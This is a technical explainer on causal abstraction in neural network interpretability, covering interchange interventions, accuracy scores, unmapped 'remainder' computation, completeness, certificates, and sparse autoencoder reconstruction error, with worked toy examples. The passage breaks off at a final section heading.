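# Unexplained computation outside a high-level abstraction of a neural network

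## Networks, causal models and abstractions

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations, using numbers called weights that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can compute every intermediate value exactly, but a list of billions of multiplications explains very little about why the network gave a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for simpler descriptions of the computation between input and output. One kind of description is a small causal model, called an abstraction, whose variables correspond to parts of the network's internal state. An abstraction can be correct about every part it describes and still omit other computation that affects the output. This omitted computation, the remainder, becomes a practical problem when someone wants to rely on the abstraction, for instance as a guarantee about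 how an AI system chooses its actions.

### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then changes these vectors, and a final step converts the last vector into a score for every possible next token. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes while processing a particular input, so activations change from one input to the next while the network's weights stay fixed.

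*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) described this architecture in a way that later circuit research adopted. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer takes its input from this stream, which does no processing of its own.

A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work independently and in parallel. Each head reads information from the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. The second part is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which passes the vector at each token position separately through a set of simple nonlinear units called neurons. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

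Because all these outputs add up in one place, a head in an early layer can directly affect a much later layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers, with edges from each node to everything downstream of it. The models studied, all fairly small, have between 234 and 1,188 such nodes. If single MLP neurons are the nodes instead, there are between 229,376 and 350,208. An explanation that names a dozen nodes leaves out most of them on either count, though much of what it leaves out may be irrelevant to the behavior being explained.

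### Networks as causal models

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a function for each variable, called its mechanism, that computes its value from other variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a circuit with seven variables as its running example. Four of them, $A_1$ to $A_4$, are inputs that can be 0 or 1. The variable $B_1$ is 1 when $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equal and 0 when they differ, $B_2$ does the same for $A_3$ and $A_4$, and the output $C$ is 1 when $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

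Intervening on such a model means overwriting a mechanism. If we hold $B_2$ at 1, the inputs $A_3$ and $A_4$ no longer affect $C$, which now equals $B_1$. Interventions of this kind let us determine what would have happened, which we often cannot do from observation alone.

A neural network is already a causal model. Its activations are the variables, and the arithmetic that produces them supplies the mechanisms. An experimenter can pause the computation partway, replace any activation with any other number, and let the rest run. Economists and neuroscientists have far less access to the systems they study. Lorenz and Tull (2026) point out in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that the detailed causal model of a network is perfectly known from the start. The hard part is relating it to a second model that a person can understand.

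### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of one behavior. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, give the standard small example. A language model tends to predict "B" after the text "ABABA", and the proposed circuit consists of attention heads that locate an earlier "A" and heads that pick up the token after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that this account is incomplete under a stricter definition of mechanism, because it does not explain how the model recognizes the repeating pattern or how the retrieved "B" becomes the prediction.

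Whether a circuit is enough to produce a behavior depends on what the experimenter does to the rest of the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a circuit's variables as sufficient for the behavior only "under specified interventions".

Ablation is the crudest of these interventions. The experimenter replaces a component's output with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with its value from another input, and observes what changes. If zeroing the heads in the "ABABA" circuit makes the model stop predicting "B", those heads mattered. Li and Subramani zeroed the circuits they had found for six tasks, including addition and answering exam questions. For most tasks, this hurt accuracy more than zeroing a random set of components of the same size and type. But for circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers, zeroing the circuit of a *different* task hurt nearly as much,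 with a gap of 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for the other. So an ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that ablation tests whether a network uses a concept but does not reveal how.

Activation patching is more informative because it inserts a meaningful value. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They ran the model on "6+8=" and copied part of an activation from the middle of the network into a run on an unrelated question about months. If the model handles months by ordinary addition, the copied sum, 14, should make it answer February, because month 14 is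 the second month of the following year. Such patches produced the predicted month about as often as the unpatched model answers comparable questions correctly.

An interchange intervention is the same operation used to test a prediction, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose using the two terms as synonyms. The network runs on one input, the base, while one internal part is set to the value it has on another input, the source. Feucht and colleagues used "two months after April" as a base and "six months after October" as a source. If some part of the activation holds only the starting month, replacing it with its value from the source should make the model compute two months after October and answer December.

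The starting month does not sit in any single neuron, so the swap has to pick out a few directions in the vector. Write $\mathbf{h}_b$ and $\mathbf{h}_s$ for the activation on the base and on the source, and let the columns of $\mathbf{R}$ be $k$ perpendicular directions of length one. The new activation is

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_b + \mathbf{R}\left(\mathbf{R}^\top \mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{R}^\top \mathbf{h}_b\right).$$

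This replaces the base's coordinates along those $k$ directions with the source's and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Distributed alignment search trains $\mathbf{R}$ so that swaps give the predicted answers. Eight directions worked best for months. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, but swapping the *answer* month now worked. This suggests that the layer takes in the starting month and the number of months to add, and outputs their sum.

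### The matching condition

The months experiment compares a network with a small causal model that takes a starting month and an offset and returns a new month. The small model counts as an abstraction of the network only if the two agree under interventions as well as on ordinary runs.

Call the network $\mathcal{L}$, for low-level, and the small model $\mathcal{H}$, for high-level. Two translations connect them. The first, $\tau$, turns a state of the network into a state of the small model, and the second, $\omega$, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the small model. The small model is an abstraction of the network when

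$$\tau\left(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\right) = \mathrm{Run}\left(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\right)$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. On the left, one intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the outcome. On the right, one translates the intervention first and runs the small model instead. Both routes must end in the same place. Lorenz and Tull call this consistency requirement the fundamental rule of abstraction, and show that most of the competing definitions in the literature are versions of it.

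In practice, the translations come from an alignment, which gives each variable of the small model its own group of network variables and a rule for turning the group's values into a value of that variable. These groups don't overlap, and they are the mapped parts of the network. The remaining network variables are the unmapped parts. They go into one extra group, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe them as "forgotten".

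A network small enough to check by hand makes this concrete. Geiger, Harding and Icard match their seven-variable circuit to a network of thirteen numbers, a cut-down version of one that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues had wired by hand. It has four inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$, two rows of four hidden units, and one output. Each unit in the first row computes a difference and turns negative results into zero: the four differences are $x_1-x_2$, $x_2-x_1$, $x_3-x_4$ and $x_4-x_3$. The first two units therefore add up to $p=|x_1-x_2|$ and the other two to $q=|x_3-x_4|$. The second row and the output together compute

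$$|p-q| - 0.99\,p - 0.99\,q,$$

again with negative results turned into zero. An output of zero translates to $C=1$ and a positive output to $C=0$. The alignment gives $B_1$ the first two hidden units, with the rule that $B_1=1$ when they are equal, and gives $B_2$ the next two. The second hidden row belongs to no variable.

For the base input $(1,1,0,1)$, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the circuit gives $C=0$. The network has $p=0$ and $q=1$, and its output is 0.01, which also translates to $C=0$. The source input is $(1,0,0,0)$, where the first pair differs. Copying the first two hidden units from the source run into the base run gives $p=1$ and $q=1$. The expression is then $-1.98$, so the output is zero, which translates to $C=1$. In the circuit, the same swap sets $B_1$ to 0. $B_2$ is already 0, so the two are equal and $C=1$. The network and the circuit also agree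 for every other choice of base and source.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Exact agreement is too much to hope for in a trained language model, so researchers report a share. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of base and source pairs on which the network and the abstraction give the same output after corresponding swaps:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{network output after the swap} = \text{abstraction output after the swap}\right].$$

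The bracket equals 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of pairs. If the base and source are always the same input, swapping changes nothing, and the measure is just how often the network and the abstraction give the same output.

In the thirteen-number network, a wrong alignment lowers the score. With input values restricted to 0 and 1, there are 16 inputs and 256 pairs, and the alignment above scores 100% on swaps of $B_1$. If $B_1$ is instead matched to the first hidden unit alone, the score falls to 176 of 256 pairs, or just under 69%, because that unit detects $x_1>x_2$ but not $x_2>x_1$. The network's ordinary behavior is the same under both alignments, so the mistake shows up only in the swaps.

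Complete checks like this are possible only for toy examples. Even a variant with three shapes in place of 0 and 1 has 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs for a single variable, and nobody can list all the possible inputs to a language model. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports the proposed correspondence on the tested pairs but does not establish that the matching condition holds exactly. An average score can also hide differences between kinds of input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs into regions where an abstraction predicts swaps well or badly, and bad predictions in a region sometimes suggest that the abstraction lacks a variable.

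In the version that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes, the measure is also weaker than the matching condition because it compares final outputs, whereas the condition requires every translated variable to agree. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that matching under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for an abstraction to be faithful, meaning that it describes what the network really does in the parts the abstraction covers.

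### Targets stated over mechanisms

Developers mostly specify what they want from an AI system in terms of behavior. A mechanism-based target also constrains the internal computation that produces the behavior. Suppose an operator tells a clinic's scheduling assistant to keep waiting times short. The assistant meets a behavioral target if its schedules have short waits. To meet a mechanism-based target, it must also choose those schedules through an internal variable that represents the stated goal. In the corresponding abstraction, the operator's instruction sets a goal variable $G$, and $G$ and the day's bookings together determine the schedule.

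Interchange interventions can test this requirement. We run the assistant once with the instruction about waiting times and once with an instruction to minimize overtime, then replace the value of $G$ in the first run with its value from the second. The schedule should change to one that minimizes overtime. An assistant that merely imitated past schedules would fail this test, even if it produced the same output on every case anyone had tried.

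John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, went further in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* and proposed setting a system's goal by changing its internals. The post *the pointer resolution problem* breaks the plan into three steps: find the system's internal concept for whatever it should pursue, find the internal process that searches for actions, and rewire the search to aim at that concept. One objection in that post is that the system's concepts may be too fuzzy for this, even if the system contains something that corresponds to human concerns. This is also a serious difficulty for the clinic example, because the test assumes that there is a $G$ to find.

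Such a target is better written over an abstraction than over weights because very different networks can realize the same abstraction. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, makes the individual weights look quite different but leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues trained a network on the shape task that they had first solved by hand. They could not tell from its weights what it was computing, but after a suitable rotation of its activations, the same small algorithm was an abstraction of it. A target written over particular weights would therefore be useless after the next training run, but one written over an abstraction can carry over to any network that has a matching alignment.

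A drawback of the target is that it places conditions only on mapped parts. This doesn't matter in the thirteen-number network, because we can see from the weights that the four unmapped units just pass the comparison along to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mapped part for the starting month is eight directions of the residual stream, at one token position and one depth. The swaps come out right more than 95% of the time, but we can't tell from the weights what the rest of the network is doing.

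## How an abstraction can pass its tests and miss computation

The matching condition applies only to interventions that the abstraction translates. In what Geiger, Harding and Icard call a constructive abstraction, these are the interventions that overwrite whole groups of mapped variables. If an experimenter overwrites an unmapped variable, the condition does not constrain the result.

For example, on the input $(1,1,0,1)$, the unmapped second hidden row of the thirteen-number network holds the values 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the output is $1-0.99=0.01$, or $C=0$. Setting the second unit of that row to zero, while leaving the first row alone so that $B_1$ stays at 1 and $B_2$ at 0, lowers the output expression to $-0.99$. The network then outputs zero, and $C$ becomes 1. The circuit never gives $C=1$ when $B_1$ and $B_2$ differ, but this mismatch doesn't count against it because the intervention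 has no translation in the circuit.

The rule in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues is worded slightly differently and, read literally, would demand more. They translate a network intervention whenever the network states it permits map onto exactly the states that some high-level intervention permits. An intervention that sets a whole mapped group and one forgotten unit can meet this condition, since the translation ignores the forgotten unit. Exact agreement would then require the forgotten unit to have no effect of its own. In practice, people test the weaker requirement. When Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues check their hand-built network for the shape task, for example, they count only input settings and swaps of mapped groups.

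A variable can be unmapped without being part of the remainder. Another example in the same paper is a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden units compute $x_1-x_2$, $x_2-x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$, with negative results set to zero, and the output is half their sum. Forgetting the third unit properly means rewriting the output's mechanism so that it computes $x_1+x_2$ directly from the inputs. This removes the unit from the model but keeps its effect. The abstraction misses computation when someone forgets a variable without adding the arrow that should replace it.

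### A perfect score with a second path

Two internal numbers are enough to build a case of this. The input $x$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. Two units, $u$ and $v$, both copy it, and the output is

$$y=\mathrm{sign}(0.7u+0.3v).$$

The proposed abstraction has a single intermediate variable, matched to $u$. This variable copies the input, and the output copies the variable. Nothing in the abstraction corresponds to $v$. There are only four pairs of base and source inputs, so we can test every swap of $u$.

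| Base | Source | $u$ after the swap | $v$ | $0.7u+0.3v$ | Network output | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $1.0$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-0.4$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $0.4$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1.0$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |

Interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, and more data could not change that, because there are no other swaps to try. Yet setting $u$ to 0 makes the output the sign of $0.3v$, which is still the sign of the input, so the network behaves exactly as before. Someone who took the perfect score to mean that the answer passes through $u$ would therefore fail to stop the behavior by removing $u$.

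The matching condition doesn't apply to the zero because $u$ never equals 0 on any input, so 0 has no corresponding value in the abstraction. This exclusion is intended. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that constructive abstraction concerns interventions limited to what actually happens in the network on its inputs.

The table still shows a trace of $v$. The weighted sum is 1.0 away from zero on ordinary runs, but only 0.4 away after a swap that puts $u$ and $v$ in conflict. The accuracy score ignores this distance, or margin, because it depends only on the sign of the sum. If $u$ has weight $w$ and $v$ has weight $1-w$, the score is 100% for every $w$ above one half, while the margin after a conflicting swap is $2w-1$. At $w=0.51$, the unmapped path carries almost half of the signal and the margin is only 0.02, but the score is still perfect. Once $w$ falls below one half, the score drops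 abruptly to 50%. Experimenters could, with very little extra work, report how far the output moved as well as whether it landed on the right side.

### Four kinds of remainder

The path through $v$ is a parallel path, which operates on every run alongside the mapped one. A remainder can also come from leftover information at a mapped site, from a dormant backup, or from inputs on which the abstraction doesn't hold. These four sources are worth separating because a test that exposes one can miss another.

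Leftover information arises because the translation rule usually keeps less than the site contains. In the thirteen-number network, the rule for $B_1$ records whether the first two hidden units are equal and discards how far apart they are. This is harmless when the inputs are 0 and 1. Suppose instead that the inputs can be any real numbers, and that the first pair differs by 0.001 and the second by 1. Both pairs are unequal, so the circuit gives $C=1$. The network computes $0.999-0.99099$, which is positive and therefore means $C=0$. The mapped site always contained the size of the difference, but it only mattered once the range of inputs was wider. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to rebuild activations from a small number of active features, and the part of an activation it fails to rebuild is the best-studied leftover information of this kind in language models.

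A dormant backup is harder to detect than a parallel path. Suppose the toy network instead copies $u$ to its output whenever $u$ is nonzero, and copies $v$ only when $u$ is 0. All four swaps still give the correct result, and the margin now stays at 1.0. Only removing $u$, not swapping between real inputs, reveals that $v$ has any role. Some attention heads in trained language models behave roughly like this backup.

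An abstraction can fail on particular inputs even without a second component. The same site may hold one quantity on some inputs and a different quantity on others, in which case an average score describes neither group. For this kind of failure, at least, there are methods that look for the boundary between the two groups.

### Finding the inputs that an abstraction explains

An early approach was to search for the largest set of inputs on which an abstraction held perfectly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, consider this too rigid, since a single failed swap rules out a hypothesis. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and compared several accounts of how far the addition had got at each layer. In the first four layers the three numbers were still separate,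 and by layer 11 only their total remained. In the layers between, none of the informative accounts was right about every swap. An abstraction that adds the first two numbers and then the third did better than those starting with another pair, probably because the model reads from left to right and has no access to the third number while processing the second. They concluded that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

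So they let different inputs have different abstractions. For each candidate abstraction, they draw a graph in which every input is a node, and the edge between two inputs records how many of the two possible swaps came out as predicted. A greedy search collects the largest set of inputs on which some candidate meets a chosen accuracy, sets those inputs aside, and repeats. Any inputs left over are assigned to a trivial abstraction, which computes the answer in a single step and is never wrong because it specifies nothing about the steps in between. The share of inputs assigned to the other abstractions measures how much the combined hypothesis explains, and the leftover share measures what remains unexplained.

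The second task, evaluating short true-or-false expressions, has only 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to come out right, individual abstractions covered half of the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When 80% accuracy was enough, all the abstractions, single and combined, covered every input. An abstraction can therefore reach 80% accuracy on every input while being exact on less than half of them.

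*Bucketing the Good Apples* also starts from a graph of inputs, with an edge between two inputs only if swaps in both directions match the abstraction for every variable. The abstraction is exact on any set of inputs in which every pair has an edge. Finding the largest such set is computationally intractable in general, so the experiments use sets in which 98% of the pairs have edges. For models with too many inputs to list, the method adds a classifier that learns to predict which unseen inputs belong to the set.

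In one experiment, this exposed a missing variable. GPT-2 small learned to evaluate "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$". The experimenters deliberately started with an abstraction whose only variable was the final answer, and matched it to a site partway through the network, where about 78% of swaps gave the right output. On the inputs where the match was good, "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was nearly always false. The answer then equals $o_3$, so a site that holds only $o_3$ appears to hold the answer. When the experimenters gave "$o_1$ and $o_2$" its own variable and repeated the procedure, they recovered the full structure of the computation.

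The gaps were larger in a pretrained model. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, read ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. In the abstraction, the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions, and the abstraction held mainly for the first three statements and the last one. The model still answers more than 98% of the questions correctly, so it must rely largely on something else for the middle six.

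An alignment can score well inside a region because the tests there are easy to pass. The same method was applied to an alignment for the language spoken in a given city, in Llama-3.1-8B, where held-out accuracy was just 14.3%. It found one region of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98% accuracy. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer at English, so an intervention that did nothing would pass most such tests. The regions are useful for showing where the alignment breaks down, but they are weak evidence that it works anywhere.

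### A certificate that assumed too much

One could try to find a few interventions whose results determine how the network responds to all the others, instead of averaging over swaps. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built such a procedure in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* and tested it on small image networks where they could check every answer.

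Each image in the simpler version of the experiment shows three handwritten digits in red or green ink. The first digit selects one of the other two, the left one if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The network must output whether the selected digit is 5 or more. A separate encoder reads each digit and compresses it into a single bit, and a final part of the network computes the answer from the three bits. In all the images that the auditor sees before intervening, large digits are red and small ones are green. A bit might therefore encode whether the digit is large, whether it is red, whether it is both, or whether it is at least one of the two, and the auditor cannot distinguish these possibilities using 5,000 such images. With four possibilities for each of the three bits, there are 64 candidate abstractions.

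The procedure repeatedly picks an intervention that makes the fewest changes among those on which the remaining candidates disagree, runs it on the network, and discards the candidates that predicted the result incorrectly. An intervention can recolor a digit, replace it with one of the other size, or, in the paper's white-box setting, overwrite a bit directly. The procedure stops when the remaining candidates agree about every intervention up to a given number of changes, and then certifies their shared predictions.

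The guarantee holds if the true abstraction is among the 64 candidates. The true abstraction predicts every answer correctly, so the procedure never discards it, and when all the survivors agree, they agree with it. Khanzadeh and colleagues did 53,496 runs in which one of the candidates described the network, and every certificate was correct. With image edits alone, six interventions were always enough to cover all edits of up to two changes.

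Without the assumption, though, agreement among the surviving candidates does not show that they are right. The 64 candidates cover everything that the three bits might track, but all of them are built on the assumption that the answer depends on the digits only through those bits. Interventions chosen to distinguish the candidates can't test this completeness assumption, because every candidate shares it.

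To test what happens when no candidate describes the network, the experimenters trained ten "bypass" networks. In these, the pointer's bit correctly encodes the pointer's size, but the rest of the network doesn't use that bit. It uses a second encoding of the pointer, which depends on color. Flipping the pointer's bit therefore has no effect, although all 64 candidates imply that it redirects the network to the other digit. Because the candidates agree on this, the procedure assumes it is true. In one run, it flipped the bit to examine the left digit and treated the unchanged output as information about that digit. In the white-box setting, with up to two changes allowed, every certificate issued for a bypass network was void.

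The networks' test results did not reveal this. The networks scored 100% on held-out images of the usual kind, and the pointer's bit matched the size of 99% of digits in the unexpected color, so anyone who only read the bit would have concluded that the network relied on size. Certificates restricted to image edits were also all correct, because "the network goes by the pointer's color" accurately describes its behavior, and only the claim about the internal route was false.

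Random checks worked much better than clever ones here. Twenty randomly chosen interventions refuted 93% of the void certificates, and a version of the procedure that chose its interventions at random from the start found the mismatch in 97% of runs. This is a good reason for any test to include some interventions that nobody expects to be informative. Random interventions can still miss subtler mismatches. The bypass leaves the mapped bit with no influence, so a single well-placed flip reveals the problem. In the 0.7/0.3 network, the mapped unit does control the output, and random swaps of $u$ would never produce a contradiction.

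### What completeness requires

All of these cases call for a second condition next to faithfulness. Let $m$ be the values of the mapped variables, $r$ the state of the rest of the network, and $Y(m,r)$ the outcome of interest. An abstraction is complete for that outcome when

$$Y(m,r)=Y(m,r')\quad\text{for every } m \text{ and all } r,r'\in\mathcal{R}(m),$$

where $\mathcal{R}(m)$ is the set of states that we allow the rest of the network to take while the mapped variables stay at $m$. Put less formally, once we hold the abstraction's variables fixed, changes elsewhere make no difference to the outcome.

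The philosopher James Woodward calls this relation conditional irrelevance in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2021), and ties it closely to what he calls realization independence. A gas in a sealed container at a given temperature has practically the same pressure whichever molecular arrangement produces that temperature, so an explanation of the pressure can leave the arrangement out. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues connect their operation of forgetting variables to the same literature, and say it essentially guarantees that the remaining causes are insensitive to the background. That guarantee covers only the changes one has agreed to count, as the second hidden row of the thirteen-number network showed.

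The bypass networks fail the condition. Changing the pointer's color changes the answer but leaves the pointer's bit the same, because the bit tracks size.

Whether the abstraction of the 0.7/0.3 network is complete depends on the choices left open in the definition. If the outcome is the sign and $v$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the abstraction is complete, since $v$ never outweighs $u$. If the outcome is the weighted sum, it is incomplete, because with $u$ held at $+1$ the sum is 1.0 or 0.4 depending on $v$. It is also incomplete for the sign if $v$ can go as low as $-3$, because with $u$ still at $+1$ the sum becomes $0.7-0.9=-0.2$. Setting $u$ to 0 is a different experiment, which tests whether the rest of the network could work without the mapped variable. An abstraction can be complete in the sense above even if it could.

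The thirteen-number network raises the same issue. If $\mathcal{R}(m)$ contains only states that arise from changing the inputs while the first hidden row is held fixed, the second row cannot change and the abstraction is complete. The abstraction is incomplete if we may also set the second row freely. The first choice seems better for most purposes, since a relay that faithfully passes on a mapped variable is hardly an omission. Either way, a claim of completeness means little unless we specify the outcome and the permitted changes. For the clinic's scheduling assistant, the permitted changes would need to cover internal states produced by bookings and instructions that nobody tried during testing.

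Closure is a related idea from the study of complex systems. *Software in the Natural World* (Rosas et al., 2024) defines a high-level process as informationally closed when its own past predicts its future as well as the full low-level past would. The process is causally closed when the smallest machine that predicts it from its own past is the same as the smallest machine that predicts it from the low-level past. It is computationally closed when the high-level machine can be obtained by merging states of the low-level system's own machine.

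Closure and completeness both mean that lower-level detail adds nothing, but an abstraction can satisfy one and fail the other. On these definitions, closure concerns predicting a process as it normally unfolds. In the 0.7/0.3 network, $v$ always equals $u$ on ordinary runs, so knowing $v$ in addition to $u$ improves no prediction, even of the weighted sum. Only an intervention that gives $u$ and $v$ different values reveals that the sum depends on both. Closure is too weak to find the remainders that matter here because no purely predictive criterion can distinguish two redundant paths from one.

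### Many perfect abstractions of one network

If a perfect score meant that an abstraction had captured everything relevant, few abstractions of a given network should achieve one. To count how many do, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough that they could try every circuit. It has two hidden layers of three units each and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

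In one neural network, 85 different circuits each computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings of its units as logic gates. A search in the other direction started with just two candidate algorithms and tested which parts of the network might implement each one. Both fit, and together they had 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, even after redundant versions were dropped.

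As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of alignments, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

Some of this multiplicity may be harmless, as when the same variable appears at two successive depths. But two perfect alignments often differ on which units matter or what they compute, and a unit that one leaves unmapped may be essential to the other. A perfect score therefore can't show that the unmapped part is idle. Méloux and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and suggest stricter criteria that would require a causal justification for leaving components out of an explanation.

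Méloux and colleagues also note that if an explanation predicts what the network will do and lets people control it, it may not matter that other explanations would do as well. That seems reasonable for many engineering purposes, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee control. In the 0.7/0.3 network, the abstraction predicts every swap, yet removing its one internal variable achieves nothing. One could also fairly object that these are toy networks. Méloux and colleagues reply that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear at scale, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

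The number of perfect abstractions also depends on which translation rules one allows. All the rules described so far are simple, such as checking whether two units are equal or reading off a few directions of a vector. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any function and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network then matches every algorithm perfectly. They also tested language models whose weights were still random on completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". These models cannot do the task, but flexible enough maps still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

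If every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can work out from it whatever value the algorithm's variable should have, much as a lookup table would. After a swap, the map can send each combination of values to an activation that happens to make the network produce the required output. The map is then doing the computation that we attribute to the network when it passes the test. Geiger, Harding and Icard recall an older version of this problem in philosophy, the "triviality arguments", which convinced many that a mapping between physical and computational states is too easy to construct to establish that a system really implements a computation.

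Requiring completeness does not solve this problem, because an unrestricted map can take in the entire activation and leave nothing unmapped. The maps have to be restricted first, usually to linear ones, but then anything the network stores in a more complicated form becomes part of the remainder.

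## What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

Similarly, a sparse autoencoder can only represent a network's activations as sums of a few fixed directions, each with its own strength. Researchers have measured the reconstruction error of hundreds of autoencoders, but they still disagree about what the error contains and how much of it the network uses.

### Encoder, decoder and error

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor variables for an abstraction. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French. With more features than dimensions, the features' directions have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover the features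 despite this overlap, on the assumption that only a few are present on any one input.

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation with $d$ numbers. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$ of $m$ numbers, called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\mathbf{z}=\sigma\left(\mathbf{W}_{enc}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{dec})+\mathbf{b}_{enc}\right),\qquad \mathrm{SAE}(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{dec}.$$

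Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{dec}$ is the direction that one latent contributes, and together the columns form the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. In a TopK autoencoder it keeps the $k$ largest, and in a JumpReLU autoencoder it keeps every latent that exceeds its own learned threshold. Training minimizes

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathrm{SAE}(\mathbf{x})\rVert^2+S(\mathbf{z}),$$

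where $S$ is a penalty on active latents. TopK doesn't need the penalty because it fixes their number directly.

The reconstruction error is $\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{x}-\mathrm{SAE}(\mathbf{x})$. To compare autoencoders, researchers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathrm{SAE}(\mathbf{x})\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2},$$

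where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always guessing the average scores 1.

The training objective causes some of the error. Many early autoencoders used an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each unit of latent strength. Suppose a feature has strength $a$ and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction for it. The latent strength $z$ that minimizes $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ is $a-\lambda/2$ when $a$ is above $\lambda/2$, and $0$ otherwise. The autoencoder therefore reconstructs strong features too weakly and drops weak ones entirely.

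### Why a larger dictionary helps only up to a point

If the error consisted only of features that the dictionary had no room for, enough extra latents should remove it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, first released in 2024). They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents, and fitted a formula for the unexplained variance. A plain power law, in which the error keeps shrinking toward zero, fitted noticeably worse than a power law with a constant added.

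With 32 active latents, their fit for GPT-4 works out to roughly

$$\mathrm{FVU}\approx 1.49\,m^{-0.163}+0.20.$$

Increasing the number of latents from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers the unexplained variance from 53% to 43%. Under this formula, no dictionary, however large, would bring it below 20%. Allowing 512 active latents lowers this limit to about 16%.

That constant can't be a true lower limit on the error. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct everything with a single active latent, by having one latent for every possible activation. Such an autoencoder would be a lookup table, as uninformative as the unrestricted maps that match any algorithm to any network. Shi and colleagues treat the constant as a property of the fitted curve, and note that nobody has derived it from the theory of superposition. It does describe the results for the range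 of sizes that people have trained.

Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a constant term. They suggested that activations might contain something other than sparse features, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. They also trained autoencoders on pure Gaussian noise. According to Shi and colleagues, the error in that experiment scaled as dictionary size to the power of about $-0.04$, compared with $-0.26$ for GPT-2 small. A larger dictionary would therefore barely reduce the error from a noise-like part of an activation, and the error curve would flatten as if it were approaching a floor.

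### Predicting the error from the activation
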